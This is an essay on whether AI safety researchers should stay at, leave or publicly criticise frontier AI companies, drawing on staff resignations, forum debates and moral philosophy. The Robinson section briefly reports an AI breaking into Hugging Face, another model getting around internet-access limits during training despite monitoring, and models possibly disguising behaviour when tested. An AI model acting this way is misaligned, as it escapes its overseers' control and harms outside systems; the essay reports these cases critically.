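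The commenter who suggested 0.3% did not think the figure mattered much, because even 0.3% would be enough for useful safety work. The more serious objection was that "approximately zero useful things" can be done without making someone else's work harder. Large companies' systems are complicated, and even asking another team for information takes up its time. Another commenter agreed, adding that people in such companies move on as soon as something barely works, so any later change needs a benefit that justifies the risk of breaking it. Someone replied that Google's systems are unusually complicated, and that the ten would mostly deal with AI used inside the company.

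The critic allowed that monitoring the company's internal use of AI after the fact was a likely exception. Nobody would have to wait for approval, and the same records could provide analysis the company wanted anyway. This makes Shlegeris's plan more believable, but such monitoring prevents further harm only if somebody acts on the findings. The ten have no authority to shut a system down, so they would still have to persuade a manager, perhaps while the company is racing a competitor.

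Commenters also objected that ten safety researchers chosen at random might achieve little, and the commenter who defended the 3% figure accepted that some of them would need unusual drive and political skill. The company might keep teams from sharing information, move its most important project into a small trusted group, stop researchers from publishing evidence of danger, or decide that people worried about AI cause trouble and stop hiring them. These objections narrow the argument to the claim that well-chosen insiders can help if they have access to the most dangerous systems and at least one manager who listens.

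#### Where such people should work

One reader asked whether the essay implied that fewer safety staff should resign in protest. Someone who had talked to many former AI company employees replied that they usually advised people not to leave a company with very few safety staff, although it depended on the person's skills. This advice did not apply to Anthropic, where many people would try to put reasonable safeguards in place anyway, so one more would add much less.

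A leader's carelessness can therefore strengthen the case for taking a safety job, up to the point where managers block everything useful, but it weakens the case for endorsing the leader. The argument also makes the mass move to Microsoft that people feared in 2023 look less clearly bad. If most of OpenAI's engineers had gone, a few safety researchers who went with them might have become the insiders Shlegeris hopes for.

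### A careful company at the frontier

Some people believe a careful company can do more good by building the most advanced AI than by refusing to. According to Fortune (2026), the companies reason that no rival would act as responsibly, so they have the best chance of working out how to build extremely powerful AI safely.

According to 80,000 Hours, a careful company could test its most capable models for danger and warn others credibly, share safety research, lobby for useful laws, and set an example. In 2023, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties safeguards to how dangerous its models become. OpenAI and Google DeepMind produced similar frameworks within about a year, apparently under its influence. But companies facing the same public concern might have written such rules anyway, and the rules are only valuable if companies follow them under pressure.

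The company can have this influence only if it stays near the front, so it must keep building the kind of system it considers dangerous. If it manages that balance, work that makes it more successful could reduce risk overall, even if the work is unrelated to safety. Of the four arguments, this one offers the broadest justification for building more powerful models or raising money. It also invites self-deception, because employees at several competing companies can each believe that theirs is the responsible one. *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety* warns that the argument cannot be true of every company at once.

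### Joining a race one thinks should stop

In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), Joe Carlsmith defended taking a job at Anthropic, whose technology he thought had a double-digit percentage chance of destroying humanity's future. He had led research on AI risk at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, and was going to help write the document that describes how Anthropic's AI model, Claude, should behave. He wrote that "no private company should be in a position to impose this kind of risk", and that nobody had an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely. He thought the only viable justification for trying to build it was that someone else may build it anyway.

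Carlsmith thought that Anthropic was probably good for the world on balance, though he was less sure than he would have liked. He expected the value of its safety research, its evidence about dangerous model behaviour and its support for regulation to outweigh its contribution to the AI race. But he was wary of counting on the company to do these things when they would badly hurt its business. He also felt worse about a world without Anthropic, but noted that this comparison depended on what its staff would otherwise be doing. If they were spread across governments, nonprofits and other companies, that world might be safer than it first appears.

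Carlsmith thought a job at Anthropic could be worthwhile even if the company did more harm than good. An employee should normally expect to strengthen whatever the institution is already doing, but a particular job can push hard enough in another direction to justify taking it on its effects. Taking such a job might still be morally wrong, even if the results are good. On that question, he relied partly on a strong intuition that some people he knew were right to work at AI companies. That is fairly weak support, since people tend to judge their acquaintances' choices kindly.

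One hostile commenter thought Carlsmith had given a full justification for not working at Anthropic and then drawn the opposite conclusion. The commenter suggested he could work for an international treaty to restrain all the companies, perhaps as a lobbyist or diplomat. Someone can consistently think a company is dangerous and one job there is useful, but the commenter was right to press Carlsmith on alternatives. Carlsmith said much of his uncertainty was about whether he could do more good elsewhere, and he chose not to explain his thinking on that. Readers who follow his case that the job is worth doing therefore still cannot check whether it is better than his other options.

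An Anthropic researcher who works on making models more capable made a starker version of the argument in 2025. *Safety researchers should take a public stance*, by Mateusz Bagiński and Samuel Buteau, had urged worried employees to call publicly for a ban on building artificial general intelligence. In the discussion that followed, the researcher wrote, with about 70% confidence, that a decades-long worldwide moratorium on more capable AI would be much better than the present course. The researcher still thought the work at Anthropic was probably good on balance because it gave the company more influence, despite the drawback of speeding up AI development. The researcher would probably quit if large numbers of people at rival companies felt the same way and no competitor was going to race regardless.

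This reasoning treats the race as a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which everyone would be better off cooperating but each gains by defecting. If people at rival companies reason alike, one person's decision to quit is evidence that the others will quit too, and some decision theories say to take that into account. Let *r* be the chance that enough others make the same choice to stop the race, *B* the benefit of stopping it, and *L* the loss if the careful company gives up influence while the others continue. Quitting is then better if

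*r* × *B* > (1 − *r*) × *L*.

If stopping the race is worth nine times as much as the lost influence, quitting is better once *r* exceeds 10%. So someone who strongly prefers a moratorium can have reason to quit even when cooperation is unlikely. To justify staying, the researcher must believe that the chance of cooperation is very small or that the loss of influence would be large. Carlsmith gives a reason to think the chance is small. Some competitors seem determined to continue whatever anyone else does, so a careful person's choice has no bearing on theirs.

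More recent evidence suggests that people at rival companies agree on more than they did publicly in 2025. In July 2026 employees of several leading companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement in which they asked the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that became necessary. Fortune (2026) reported that the signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and senior scientists at OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (2026), counted 1,224 signatories and noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed the letter. That makes coordination look more realistic, but signing such a request with an employer's approval is easier than resigning in the hope that competitors' staff will do the same.

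### Which acts the arguments support

The arguments apply differently to keeping a safety job, signing a letter in a crisis and speaking well of a leader.

| Argument | Staying in a safety job | Signing to hold a company together | Praising the leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deny the team to a less careful competitor | Weak for one person | Strong if a mass move is likely | Only if staff would leave without the praise |
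| Someone who cares less would take the job | Strong where few careful people apply | No direct support | No support |
| A few insiders can install safeguards | Strong if managers allow useful measures | Only if the letter preserves their access | No support, though it may justify tact |
| A careful company gains influence | Strong if the company really is more careful | Strong if it would otherwise collapse | Possible if the leader deserves trust |

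The kind of job matters as much as the company. 80,000 Hours, whose overall recommendation is "it's complicated", thinks that some jobs in safety research, security and company safety policy can reduce risk even at a company that is making the world more dangerous. Protecting a powerful model from theft is probably useful whoever runs the company, while public relations work is useful only if the company deserves to succeed. For most other roles, 80,000 Hours advises people to stay away unless they trust the leadership enough to "feel awesome" about the company as a force for good, which rules out anyone who distrusts the leader. Mikhail Samin, a critic of Anthropic, similarly has no strong objection to alignment work there but tells people not to help make its models more capable.

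80,000 Hours last substantially revised this advice in August 2024, but its job board still followed much the same approach in August 2026, listing only safety, policy and security roles at Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The organisation also has ties to the industry, and discloses that a co-founder of its largest funder is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. These ties do not make the advice wrong, and much of it is cautious. It advises people not to take a job mainly in the hope of changing a company's culture, and to keep enough savings and outside friends to be able to quit.

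The argument about a careful company's influence comes closest to justifying praise for a leader, because influence depends partly on reputation. But it assumes that the leader will use that influence well, which a distrustful employee doubts. Insiders who need managers' goodwill have a better reason to keep quiet about some disagreements, but that does not justify saying things they do not believe.

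Carlsmith tried to join Anthropic without endorsing it more than he intended. He accepted that taking the job would signal some approval, and he did feel better about Anthropic than about some of its competitors. So he published his disagreements before he started, including his greater concern about AI systems escaping human control. Anthropic also agreed that it would need to approve only his public writing about his work there. He did not expect to defend the company's conduct, and he did not feel obliged to speak up every time he disagreed with it. If the job kept him from writing as freely as he wanted, he would consider that a strong reason to leave.

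## The case for leaving or refusing to sign

When Joe Carlsmith explained why he was joining Anthropic, the campaigner Holly Elmore replied "Sellout", according to *The moral critic of the AI industry*. Carlsmith had already conceded a great deal to people like her, including that no private company should impose the kind of risk Anthropic was imposing.

Some critics think safety staff should leave or refuse to sign because their work does more harm than good. Others think certain work is wrong even if someone worse will do it instead. Evidence about how a company behaves could refute the first view, but it has much less bearing on the second.

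### What a company gains from its safety staff

Remmelt Ellen, a critic of the large AI companies, argues in *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research at AGI labs* that a safety researcher should expect to do harm by working at Google DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic. Ellen gives four reasons:

- Other engineers keep enlarging the models and connecting them to more of the outside world, which multiplies the ways their parts can interact. Safety researchers cannot catch up by inventing general methods of containment.
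- Safety research also helps to build products. Techniques for inspecting a model or making it follow instructions make it easier to sell, and findings about a dangerous ability can inspire others to build it.
- Competition changes the job. Managers can order researchers to do work they never signed up for, and long hours among well-paid colleagues make it harder to think clearly about safety.
- Companies use safety staff for safety-washing, which means making a company look more careful than it is. A serious-looking safety team helps to recruit idealistic engineers, lobby politicians and win customers.

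Ellen's first reason supports stopping the companies more than it supports moving the researchers, because if nobody can contain these systems, safety research is just as futile at a university. The second reason has better evidence. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published a method of training AI systems on human preferences, partly as safety research. OpenAI later used a version of it to make ChatGPT a helpful and popular product. For the third reason, Ellen repeats a third-hand rumour that Google made DeepMind's safety researchers spend some of their time on a commercial model, and admits to having no confirmation.

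Safety-washing matters most for people who distrust their leaders, because it can happen even if their research is excellent and they never praise anybody. One commenter replied to Ellen that refusing would achieve little, because someone less skilled and less worried would take the job and the safety-washing would continue, "just marginally less effectively".

That reply overlooks the fact that a replacement takes over both the good and the harm. Let *g* be the harm a researcher prevents in the job, and *h* the harm the researcher does by speeding up the company and lending it a good name. Let *x* be the share of the good that a replacement would also do, and *y* the share of the harm. Leaving is better when

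(1 − *y*) × *h* > (1 − *x*) × *g*.

Replaceability affects whether a researcher should leave only if a replacement would do a different share of the job's good than of its harm. If the shares are equal, the decision depends on whether the job does more good or harm. Suppose a famous researcher prevents 10 units of harm and causes 8. A replacement would do 80% of the good but, being unknown, only 25% of the harm. Leaving gives up 2 units of good and removes 6 units of harm, so the researcher should go, even though the job does more good than harm. For an obscure specialist with rare skills, the same calculation usually favours staying.

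Ellen would prefer that "less talented sketchy-looking people" took the safety jobs at these companies if that helped outsiders see the companies more clearly. Ellen also thinks it is a mistake to consider each job separately, because if 80,000 Hours and similar organisations stopped recommending these employers, a whole community might realise that it needed to restrict the companies. But if regulators, investors and customers barely noticed, the companies would carry on with weaker safety teams.

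Ellen complained that 80,000 Hours' job board listed roles such as product engineering and IT support at AI companies. A staff member replied that the organisation disagreed, and that even a job outside safety could be the best step for some readers. By August 2026 the board listed a narrower range of roles, which partly addresses the complaint.

### Influence and silence

Elmore objects mainly to what AI companies do to their safety staff. In 2016 she thought putting safety-minded people into OpenAI was a good idea, because the company was small and they might shape its culture. She changed her mind around the release of ChatGPT, when the companies had a valuable product and were clearly racing. In *Selling out to AI companies is bad. Period. You will be corrupted*, Elmore (2025) told employees to quit. She thought that one worried person could not influence a company of a thousand with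 duties to its investors, and that "the influence goes entirely the other way."

Elmore thinks the greatest harm is that people stay silent. Some have signed confidentiality agreements, while others want a job at one of these companies, need to cooperate with people there, or defer to friends who work there. She thinks they would all do more good by speaking publicly about the danger and supporting regulation.

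Someone asked Elmore what would happen if everyone in her intended audience left and less worried people replaced them. She expected "almost nothing" to change at the companies, while the movement outside would become clearer and more effective. Another reader wondered why the companies paid such high salaries to people who weren't helping them. A third suggested she meant that these employees had little effect on safety, though they might still be helping to build profitable products. On that reading, her view is compatible with Ellen's.

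Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher who objected to Elmore's post, doubted that people at AI companies inevitably became corrupted. He thought that wanting a job in AI policy silenced people more than working with the companies did. Working at a company can also give someone the expertise and standing to be heard. He thought a Google DeepMind paper on safety and security, for example, would have affected public debate much less if an unaffiliated group had written it. He argued that Elmore had shown, at most, that some people should keep their distance from the companies.

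This stemmed from a disagreement about what could work. Elmore thought making superhuman AI safe was not achievable but an international agreement to stop was, and she pointed to past treaties against the spread of weapons. Cotton-Barratt thought a pause would be harder to achieve than any of those treaties, because AI has enormous commercial as well as military value. He expected it to need some large change first, such as a near-consensus among scientists. If he is right, people who can produce persuasive evidence inside a company are more useful there than Elmore allows. But their silence about whether the work should continue at all matters more than that evidence if she is right.

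Neither had much evidence of how often employees had changed a company or been changed by it. Elmore's strongest example was OpenAI, where she thought the two years after ChatGPT's release had shown that the safety teams were expendable. She had to argue by analogy that Anthropic was becoming like OpenAI.

### A careful person in a hurried company

David Robinson resigned from OpenAI in October 2026 after three and a half years there. According to a Chinese account of his resignation, 凤凰网's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026), he had led the safety team's work on transparency and the drafting of the current *Preparedness Framework*, and had overseen the safety reports for 12 launches.

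Robinson explained his decision in an essay for The Atlantic. He called his colleagues smart and hard-working and didn't accuse them of bad faith, but he wrote that OpenAI fails to take enough care as it "sprints from one launch to the next" (Constantin, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*, 2026). He blamed the company's culture more than any missing rule.

OpenAI uses a method it calls iterative deployment, in which it releases a system, looks for problems and improves the safeguards. Robinson wrote that this approach, "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures grow as systems become more capable, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). He cited a summer 2026 attack in which OpenAI's AI broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. OpenAI then strengthened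 its controls, but another model still got around limits on its internet access during training. The monitoring system alerted staff but failed to shut the model down automatically.

Christiano, who had joined OpenAI's board a few weeks earlier, had written that rapid progress created a real risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the near future. Robinson argued that if this was true, trial and error had to end, because there might be no second attempt. He wanted AI companies to work more like nuclear power stations and busy airports, which use slow planning and several layers of protection so that one person's mistake does not cause a disaster. 凤凰网 (ifeng.com) reported that he had never met a colleague at OpenAI with experience in aviation safety, nuclear safety or managing risk in the financial system. He also thought companies needed a new science of alignment before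 they built much stronger models, since a model may recognise that it is being tested and disguise its behaviour.

Robinson's criticism shows a limit to the case for having a few careful insiders. Ten people can install a monitor that needs few resources without permission, but they cannot make a company wait between launches or build several independent layers of protection. Both take other people's time, which Shlegeris expects such a company to refuse to give. If the danger comes mainly from hurry, one more careful person will catch some mistakes but won't slow the company down.

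OpenAI said it was tightening security in research and testing, working more with outside testers and making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage. That same week it cancelled the launch of a model that had failed its safety tests, Constantin reported. The cancellation is evidence that OpenAI could sometimes choose caution. It doesn't fully answer Robinson's complaint, because cancelling a launch doesn't prevent harm a model does during training or testing, which is when the Hugging Face attack happened.

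Some readers dismissed the essay because Robinson had probably made a fortune from his shares before speaking out. One proposed that everyone who resigns on principle should disclose how many shares they hold and how many they have sold. Defenders replied that people without money can rarely afford to speak out, and that a critic's wealth does not make their claims false. Wealth does make resigning easier, so a wealthy person's resignation is weaker evidence of how worried they are. But it has no bearing on whether OpenAI employs people with nuclear experience, which anyone with access to its staff could check.

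### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon gave up more than most when he resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, after four months there and an earlier period at OpenAI. Anthropic employees' first shares vest after six months, so he received none, as Mills reported in *Scoop* (2026). He still owned shares in OpenAI, which gave him a possible interest in damaging Anthropic, but he accused both companies.

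"Neither company is acting responsibly," Coxon wrote on X. "They are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives." His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026).

Coxon had spent three years on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, in which it learns from huge amounts of data. He worked to make models more capable, so he counts as safety staff only because of his concerns. His job also made his case for leaving simpler than Robinson's, because his departure could slow the dangerous work without removing a safeguard.

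Coxon answered the lesser-evil argument directly in the posts, calling acceptance of the race "a hubristic gamble that should not be launched from a private company's Slack". Coxon thought that many people at OpenAI had not really taken in what was at stake, and that people at Anthropic had, but believed nobody else would act responsibly, so they had to build the technology themselves. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* summarised their reasoning as the belief that a competitor will move faster if they stop.

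Coxon gave two reasons for rejecting the gamble. The first was that trying to solve alignment at great speed would require "extraordinary confidence that there are no better trajectories available", and he didn't think anyone had grounds for it. The second was that he thought the Hugging Face attack had made an agreement between American companies to slow down more realistic. He was less hopeful about avoiding a global race, and thought that doing so might require something as drastic as a temporary ban on making models more capable. The case for staying at a careful company assumes that cooperation is very unlikely, and Coxon disputed that assumption.

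Coxon also admitted to Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep ahead of its competitors, so his account offers no evidence that the company had already become careless. This weakens his charge, but he could still consistently call the company irresponsible for racing at all, even if it followed all its own procedures. He feared that it would compromise safety, because "if you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". He also thought that a sometimes excessive paranoia about OpenAI and China could help people at Anthropic justify pressing on. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him about the danger but stayed. In the following weeks, staff at several companies issued their own warnings.

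Coxon and Carlsmith had similar beliefs about the danger but made opposite choices. Their jobs may partly explain this, since Carlsmith was going to help decide how a model should behave, while Coxon was helping to make models more powerful. They also agreed that a private company should not take such a risk. Carlsmith thought other considerations could outweigh that objection, while Coxon seems to have treated it as much closer to a reason to stop, whatever competitors did.

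### George and the keener chemist

The best-known defence of refusing when someone worse will step in comes from Bernard Williams's *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973). Utilitarianism is the view that the right act is the one with the best overall results. Williams gives George, a chemist offered work on chemical and biological weapons, strong reasons to accept. George has just finished his doctorate, is in poor health and cannot find work. His wife has to support the family, and the strain is hurting their small children. An older chemist, who could get him the job, points out that it will go to someone keener if George refuses.

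On utilitarian grounds, George should accept because his family gains and the weapons develop more slowly. Williams thought this was the wrong answer, but his main complaint was that utilitarians find it obvious. They hold George just as responsible for what the other chemist will do as for what George does himself, an idea Williams called negative responsibility. It means that other people's plans can require George to abandon the commitments he has built his life around whenever doing so would produce a better outcome. Williams thought this attacked George's integrity, meaning the connection between his actions and his deepest convictions.

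Williams did not think that refusing was always right. In another of his examples, a soldier is about to shoot twenty captives but offers to free nineteen if a visitor called Jim shoots one. Williams thought that Jim should probably accept, though he denied that the number of lives saved was all that mattered. If refusing would let a catastrophe happen, a safety researcher's position may be closer to Jim's than to George's.

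George's situation matches that of AI staff in one important way. The older chemist makes the same argument that Anthropic's employees made in Coxon's account. Coxon, like George, rejected the idea that he should do the work just because someone else would do it anyway.

The comparison is weaker for a safety researcher. The only good George could do in the laboratory is to work slowly, while a safety researcher is there to find and prevent dangers. The older chemist is certain who will replace George, whereas safety staff have to guess who would replace them. George's deepest commitment is against the weapons themselves, but many safety researchers do not oppose AI as such and are most committed to preventing a disaster. For them, integrity could be a reason to stay in an unpleasant place where they can pursue that aim. But George has a better excuse for accepting the job, since his family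 badly needs the money, while an experienced AI researcher can usually find other well-paid work.

### Arendt on support and powerlessness

In *Personal Responsibility Under Dictatorship* (1964), Hannah Arendt objected to the lesser-evil argument because she thought totalitarian governments deliberately used it to train officials and the public to accept evil. In Nazi Germany, a long series of measures against Jews came before the killing. People accepted each one because refusing would supposedly make things worse, until nothing worse was possible.

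She also argued that adults who follow orders are supporting whoever gives them, not merely obeying as a child does. No leader can do much without such support, so refusal can be powerful if enough people join in. Those who refused under Hitler often had no better theory of morality than their neighbours. They refused because they decided they could not live with themselves after doing certain things.

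Arendt's description of gradual change applies to AI companies. The Next Web noted that Anthropic gave up a unilateral commitment in its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. An employee could reasonably accept one such change as necessary for staying ahead of a worse rival. Without a red line, though, the employee would have the same reason to accept the next one.

Her point about support also fits the events of November 2023, when OpenAI's staff showed that leaders depend on their employees' consent. But the effect of refusing support depends on whom people refuse to support, and the staff used their power to help bring back a leader and remove three of the four directors who had dismissed him.

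The comparison fails in other respects. Arendt wrote about people who took part in a state's deliberate crimes, while AI companies impose a risk that their leaders say they want to avoid, in pursuit of benefits that may be real. This makes a duty to leave much less clear. But AI employees can resign without fearing arrest, so they have less excuse for staying if the work is wrong.

Arendt also thought that political responsibility requires at least a little power, and that complete powerlessness was a valid excuse for withdrawing. Her defence of withdrawal therefore applies best to staff who can change nothing. Someone who can delay a dangerous release has some power, and would need another reason to leave.

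### Dirty hands and degrees of complicity

The political theorist Michael Walzer took a position between Williams's and the utilitarians' in *Political Action: The Problem of Dirty Hands* (1973). He imagined a decent candidate who can win an important election only by promising school-building contracts to a dishonest local boss, and a leader who orders the torture of a captured rebel to find bombs hidden in apartment buildings. Walzer thought a politician could be right to do such things and still be guilty of a wrong. A good politician would feel that guilt and acknowledge it, rather than pretend to have clean hands as someone who cared only about politics would.

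A safety researcher could use Walzer's defence to justify signing a letter for a leader they distrusted, but only if they did not hide the wrong. Sutskever met this condition only partly, since he publicly regretted his part in the dismissal but kept quiet about the accusations in his memo. Campbell came closer when she told a jury that she had signed only because she feared a worse result, but she said this two and a half years later.

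Walzer also worried that nobody punishes politicians for the wrongs they do for good reasons. He admired the assassins in a play by Albert Camus, who killed for a just cause and accepted execution as their punishment. The analogy with AI staff is weakest here, because Walzer's politicians act for a public that can at least vote them out. No public chose the staff of OpenAI or Anthropic to take risks on its behalf, and those who guess wrong may lose nothing, or may even profit if the shares rise.

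Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin, in *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), ask how wrong it is to contribute to somebody else's wrongdoing. They draw on Lepora's experience as a doctor with humanitarian organisations. After the 1994 genocide in Rwanda, some of its perpetrators controlled the refugee camps across the border in Zaire and took a share of the aid. Agencies that stayed were feeding hungry families but also sustaining killers. The French section of Médecins Sans Frontières withdrew that year, while others stayed longer.

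Lepora and Goodin treat complicity as a real wrong that a large enough good can outweigh. An aid worker who stays is complicit and may still be right to stay. This view suits safety staff better than a simple choice between innocence and guilt, because it takes the details of the job into account. Someone who tests models for dangerous abilities contributes less to a reckless launch than someone who trains the model, and an executive who could have stopped the launch bears more responsibility than either. Robinson's launch reports are harder to judge, because an honest report gives outsiders evidence they can use against the company but can also reassure them that someone careful is in charge.

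The aid workers had a stronger reason to stay than most safety researchers have, because particular people in front of them would have gone hungry within days if they left. A safety researcher usually protects unknown people from a harm that may never happen, which makes the good of staying much easier to exaggerate. The aid agencies were also independent of the men who ran the camps, while an AI company pays its safety staff and can reassign them.

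### Whose interests a refusal serves

People who refuse may be protecting their own consciences while leaving other people worse off. In Jean-Paul Sartre's play *Dirty Hands* (1948), from which Walzer took his title, an experienced revolutionary mocks a young idealist for clinging to his purity. If a safety researcher resigns and a catastrophe happens because nobody else spotted the flaw, the researcher's lack of involvement does not help the victims.

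Williams answered a version of this objection in a later essay on moral self-indulgence. He agreed that something is wrong with people who care more about being a caring person than about others, but he denied that everyone who refuses on principle is like that. George may be thinking about what the weapons do to people, not about himself. The accusation can also apply to those who stay, since it is flattering to imagine being the only responsible person in the room when the decision is made.

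One way to tell the difference is to look at what people do after refusing. Coxon gave up shares, publicly described what he had heard colleagues say in private, and urged other researchers to call for different conditions. Ellen and Elmore also want people to leave so that they can change the companies from outside. The objection is stronger against someone who quits quietly, keeps a valuable stake in the company and takes no further interest in the danger, though that person has at least stopped contributing.

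Refusing to sign a letter gives up less than resigning, because the researcher keeps doing the safety work. At OpenAI in November 2023, a late refusal by an ordinary employee would have done almost no harm to others. If a famous researcher had refused publicly on the Monday morning, others might have followed, and that could have kept Emmett Shear in charge as interim chief executive or sent most of the staff to Microsoft. A researcher that influential would have needed to predict the consequences of refusing, as well as consider their principles.

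## The case for staying and disagreeing in public

Some safety staff keep the job but refuse to vouch for the company. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, came close to this in September 2026, the day after Coxon resigned. "Jacob is correct here," he wrote on X. He put the chance that AI would kill all humans within a decade at more than 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and that the company was not clearly on track to do so, The Next Web reported.

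### Staying without vouching for the company

Staying and disagreeing in public keeps the main benefit of staying, the safety work, and avoids much of the harm. For example, Anthropic can't easily use its alignment research for safety-washing once the person leading it has announced that there is no plan. In the lesser-evil argument, speaking openly lowers *C*, the harm done by the supporting act, though the company still has the researcher's labour.

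Hubinger is an imperfect example because he didn't say that he distrusted Anthropic's leaders, and he vouched for the company's effort, though not its results. His warning was also about the technology, which Anthropic's own chief executive describes as dangerous, and that is different from accusing the chief executive of dishonesty. At OpenAI, Murati kept quiet about her part in the case against Altman while she worked there, and Markov called Altman a liar only after moving to a rival.

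Some OpenAI employees were nearly as blunt as Hubinger that week. Mikita Balesni wrote on 10 September that he worked there and thought AI was more than 10% likely to kill all humans. A day later his colleague Tomek Korbak wrote, "I'm quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does", and added that he was very happy to be allowed to say so, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info* (2026). OpenAI dismissed them both about three weeks later, though they and the company disagree about why.

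### Whether speaking out is worth the lost influence

In a 2025 appeal, Bagiński and Buteau asked safety researchers to call publicly for a ban. They also wanted employees to press their companies to let staff speak without retaliation, and outsiders to judge safety researchers partly by what they were willing to say. Neel Nanda, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, declined. In the discussion that followed, he argued at length with Nate Soares, who co-wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

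Nanda did not think a ban was politically possible, or that alignment was so hard that every current plan was doomed. He expected a public statement either to go unnoticed or to annoy people at the company and reduce his influence there. He said readers could treat his silence as suspicious, but asked them to remember that he might simply disagree.

Soares replied that policymakers were confused about whether the race and the danger were real, partly because people at the companies never said that the world would be better off without the race. Talk of "lots of risk" did not make this clear. Another participant pointed out that a company can follow such talk with a request for more money, or for freedom to beat somebody less careful. Officials were not hearing researchers ask the world to stop everyone, including the researchers themselves, and Soares said that several elected officials had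 noticed this. He argued that if staff kept quiet because they expected the world to do nothing, their silence would help make that true.

Nanda's choice between being ignored and losing influence leaves out the good a statement might do if outsiders notice it. Let *p* be the chance that a remark reaches someone who can act on it, and *G* the good that would result. Let *c* be the chance that it annoys the company's leaders, and *I* the influence lost if it does. Speaking is worthwhile when

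*p* × *G* > *c* × *I*.

A famous researcher has a larger *p* than an unknown one but also a larger *c*, so fame alone doesn't settle whether to speak, though the number of people speaking might. Suppose, for illustration, that *p* is 5%, *G* is 10 units, *c* is 20% and *I* is 5 units. The expected gain is 0.5 and the expected loss is 1, so the researcher should keep quiet. If fifty colleagues also speak, leaders can hardly sideline them all, and *c* might fall to 5%. The expected loss would then be 0.25, making it worthwhile to speak even if outsiders are no more attentive than before.

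Nanda doubted this. He feared that senior figures would come to see safety researchers in general as "radical troublemakers", so that the researchers could lose more influence if more of them spoke out. He also said he would be shocked if more than 50 employees, out of thousands, were willing to call for a halt. He thought so few employees would add little when Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel-winning pioneer of AI, was already giving such warnings and the companies' chief executives were not.

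Soares thought even a dozen respected people at one company could make the idea respectable there. He expected colleagues to be easier to persuade than policy organisations, where people could reply that the worried researchers "clearly don't actually believe that", or they would act differently. People could say the same of Hubinger because he stayed, but Coxon's warning is much harder to dismiss because he gave up his job and unvested shares.

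#### Interviews and podcasts

The two men clashed most sharply over media appearances. Nanda said that large companies let employees speak to journalists if they trust them not to produce embarrassing headlines, and that communications departments often insist on the right to edit a podcast. He kept to these limits, said only things he believed, and avoided subjects where he could say nothing worthwhile. He admitted that people who watched his recent interviews might get a false picture of his views. He thought this was a real drawback but worth accepting, because such appearances were a small part of his work and nobody should expect a large company's employee to speak completely freely.

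Soares thought researchers on a podcast could mention in passing, in a friendly tone, that the situation was ridiculous and that stopping would be better, and then go back to technical questions. He did not want them to spend two hours denouncing their industry. If a company withdrew permission to speak over a remark like that, he thought working there was probably substantially worse than the researcher's next-best option. He argued that the companies use safety research as a main excuse for continuing, so researchers should not lightly give up their right to object.

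Nanda inferred much less from a restrictive media policy, because press officers are employed to protect a company's image. Their caution is weak evidence of whether engineers will adopt a safer technique or executives will make the right decision in a crisis. He also doubted that a walkout by safety researchers would take away the companies' excuse, because many other employees train models to follow instructions and not to cheat, and a company could present their work to politicians as alignment research.

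Soares had the stronger argument about what researchers owe the public, since Nanda accepted that his own interviews could mislead people. But Nanda was right that a company's press rules are weak evidence about its engineering. A researcher inside the company can learn about its engineering more directly by proposing a safeguard and seeing what happens to it.

#### Where they agreed

Both men favoured trying to change minds inside the companies. Nanda suggested writing internal memos and sharing alarming examples of what current models do. Soares thought that honest and brave attempts of this sort were probably even better than public statements for researchers little known outside their companies. He accepted that companies are too disorganised for a first warning from the press office to prove much. He thought a researcher who received one should explain why the danger from AI differs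 from an ordinary political controversy and see whether the company backed down. If it held firm, Soares would prefer the researcher to resign and give the restriction as the reason, while Nanda thought the researcher should stay for as long as the job as a whole reduced the risk.

In the same discussion, the Anthropic researcher who favoured a decades-long moratorium reported regularly saying so inside the company and suffering little socially for it, but did not expect this to be true elsewhere. A former OpenAI employee recalled being vaguely afraid to speak publicly, even at a time when they didn't much mind whether they stayed or left. They had come to think that most people who worry about bad publicity are only following what everyone else worries about, so a few people who speak honestly can change what others feel able to say. As evidence, they said that ChatGPT's release had changed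 the debate in Washington more than years of quiet persuasion had. Someone replied that this showed the effect of publicly demonstrating what AI could do, not the effect of brave individuals.

People on both sides supported one cautious wording. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that racing to build superintelligence before anybody knew how to make it safe seemed really bad, and that he wished "we could coordinate to not do that". Nanda called this obviously reasonable, because even an opponent of a ban could accept it. Soares had wanted researchers to say more. But a statement with weaker demands can attract far more signatures, as one did in July 2026.

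### A statement that would affect every company

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), signed by employees of AI companies, said that their companies believed they might soon automate AI research. It warned that AI's abilities could then grow faster than anyone's capacity to understand or control the systems. Governments, companies and the public might need "the option to buy time", but competition discouraged any company or country from slowing down alone, and nobody had a way to make everyone slow down together. The signatories therefore asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and institutional means "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

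Stan (2026) pointed out in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* that the staff did not ask anyone to slow down immediately.

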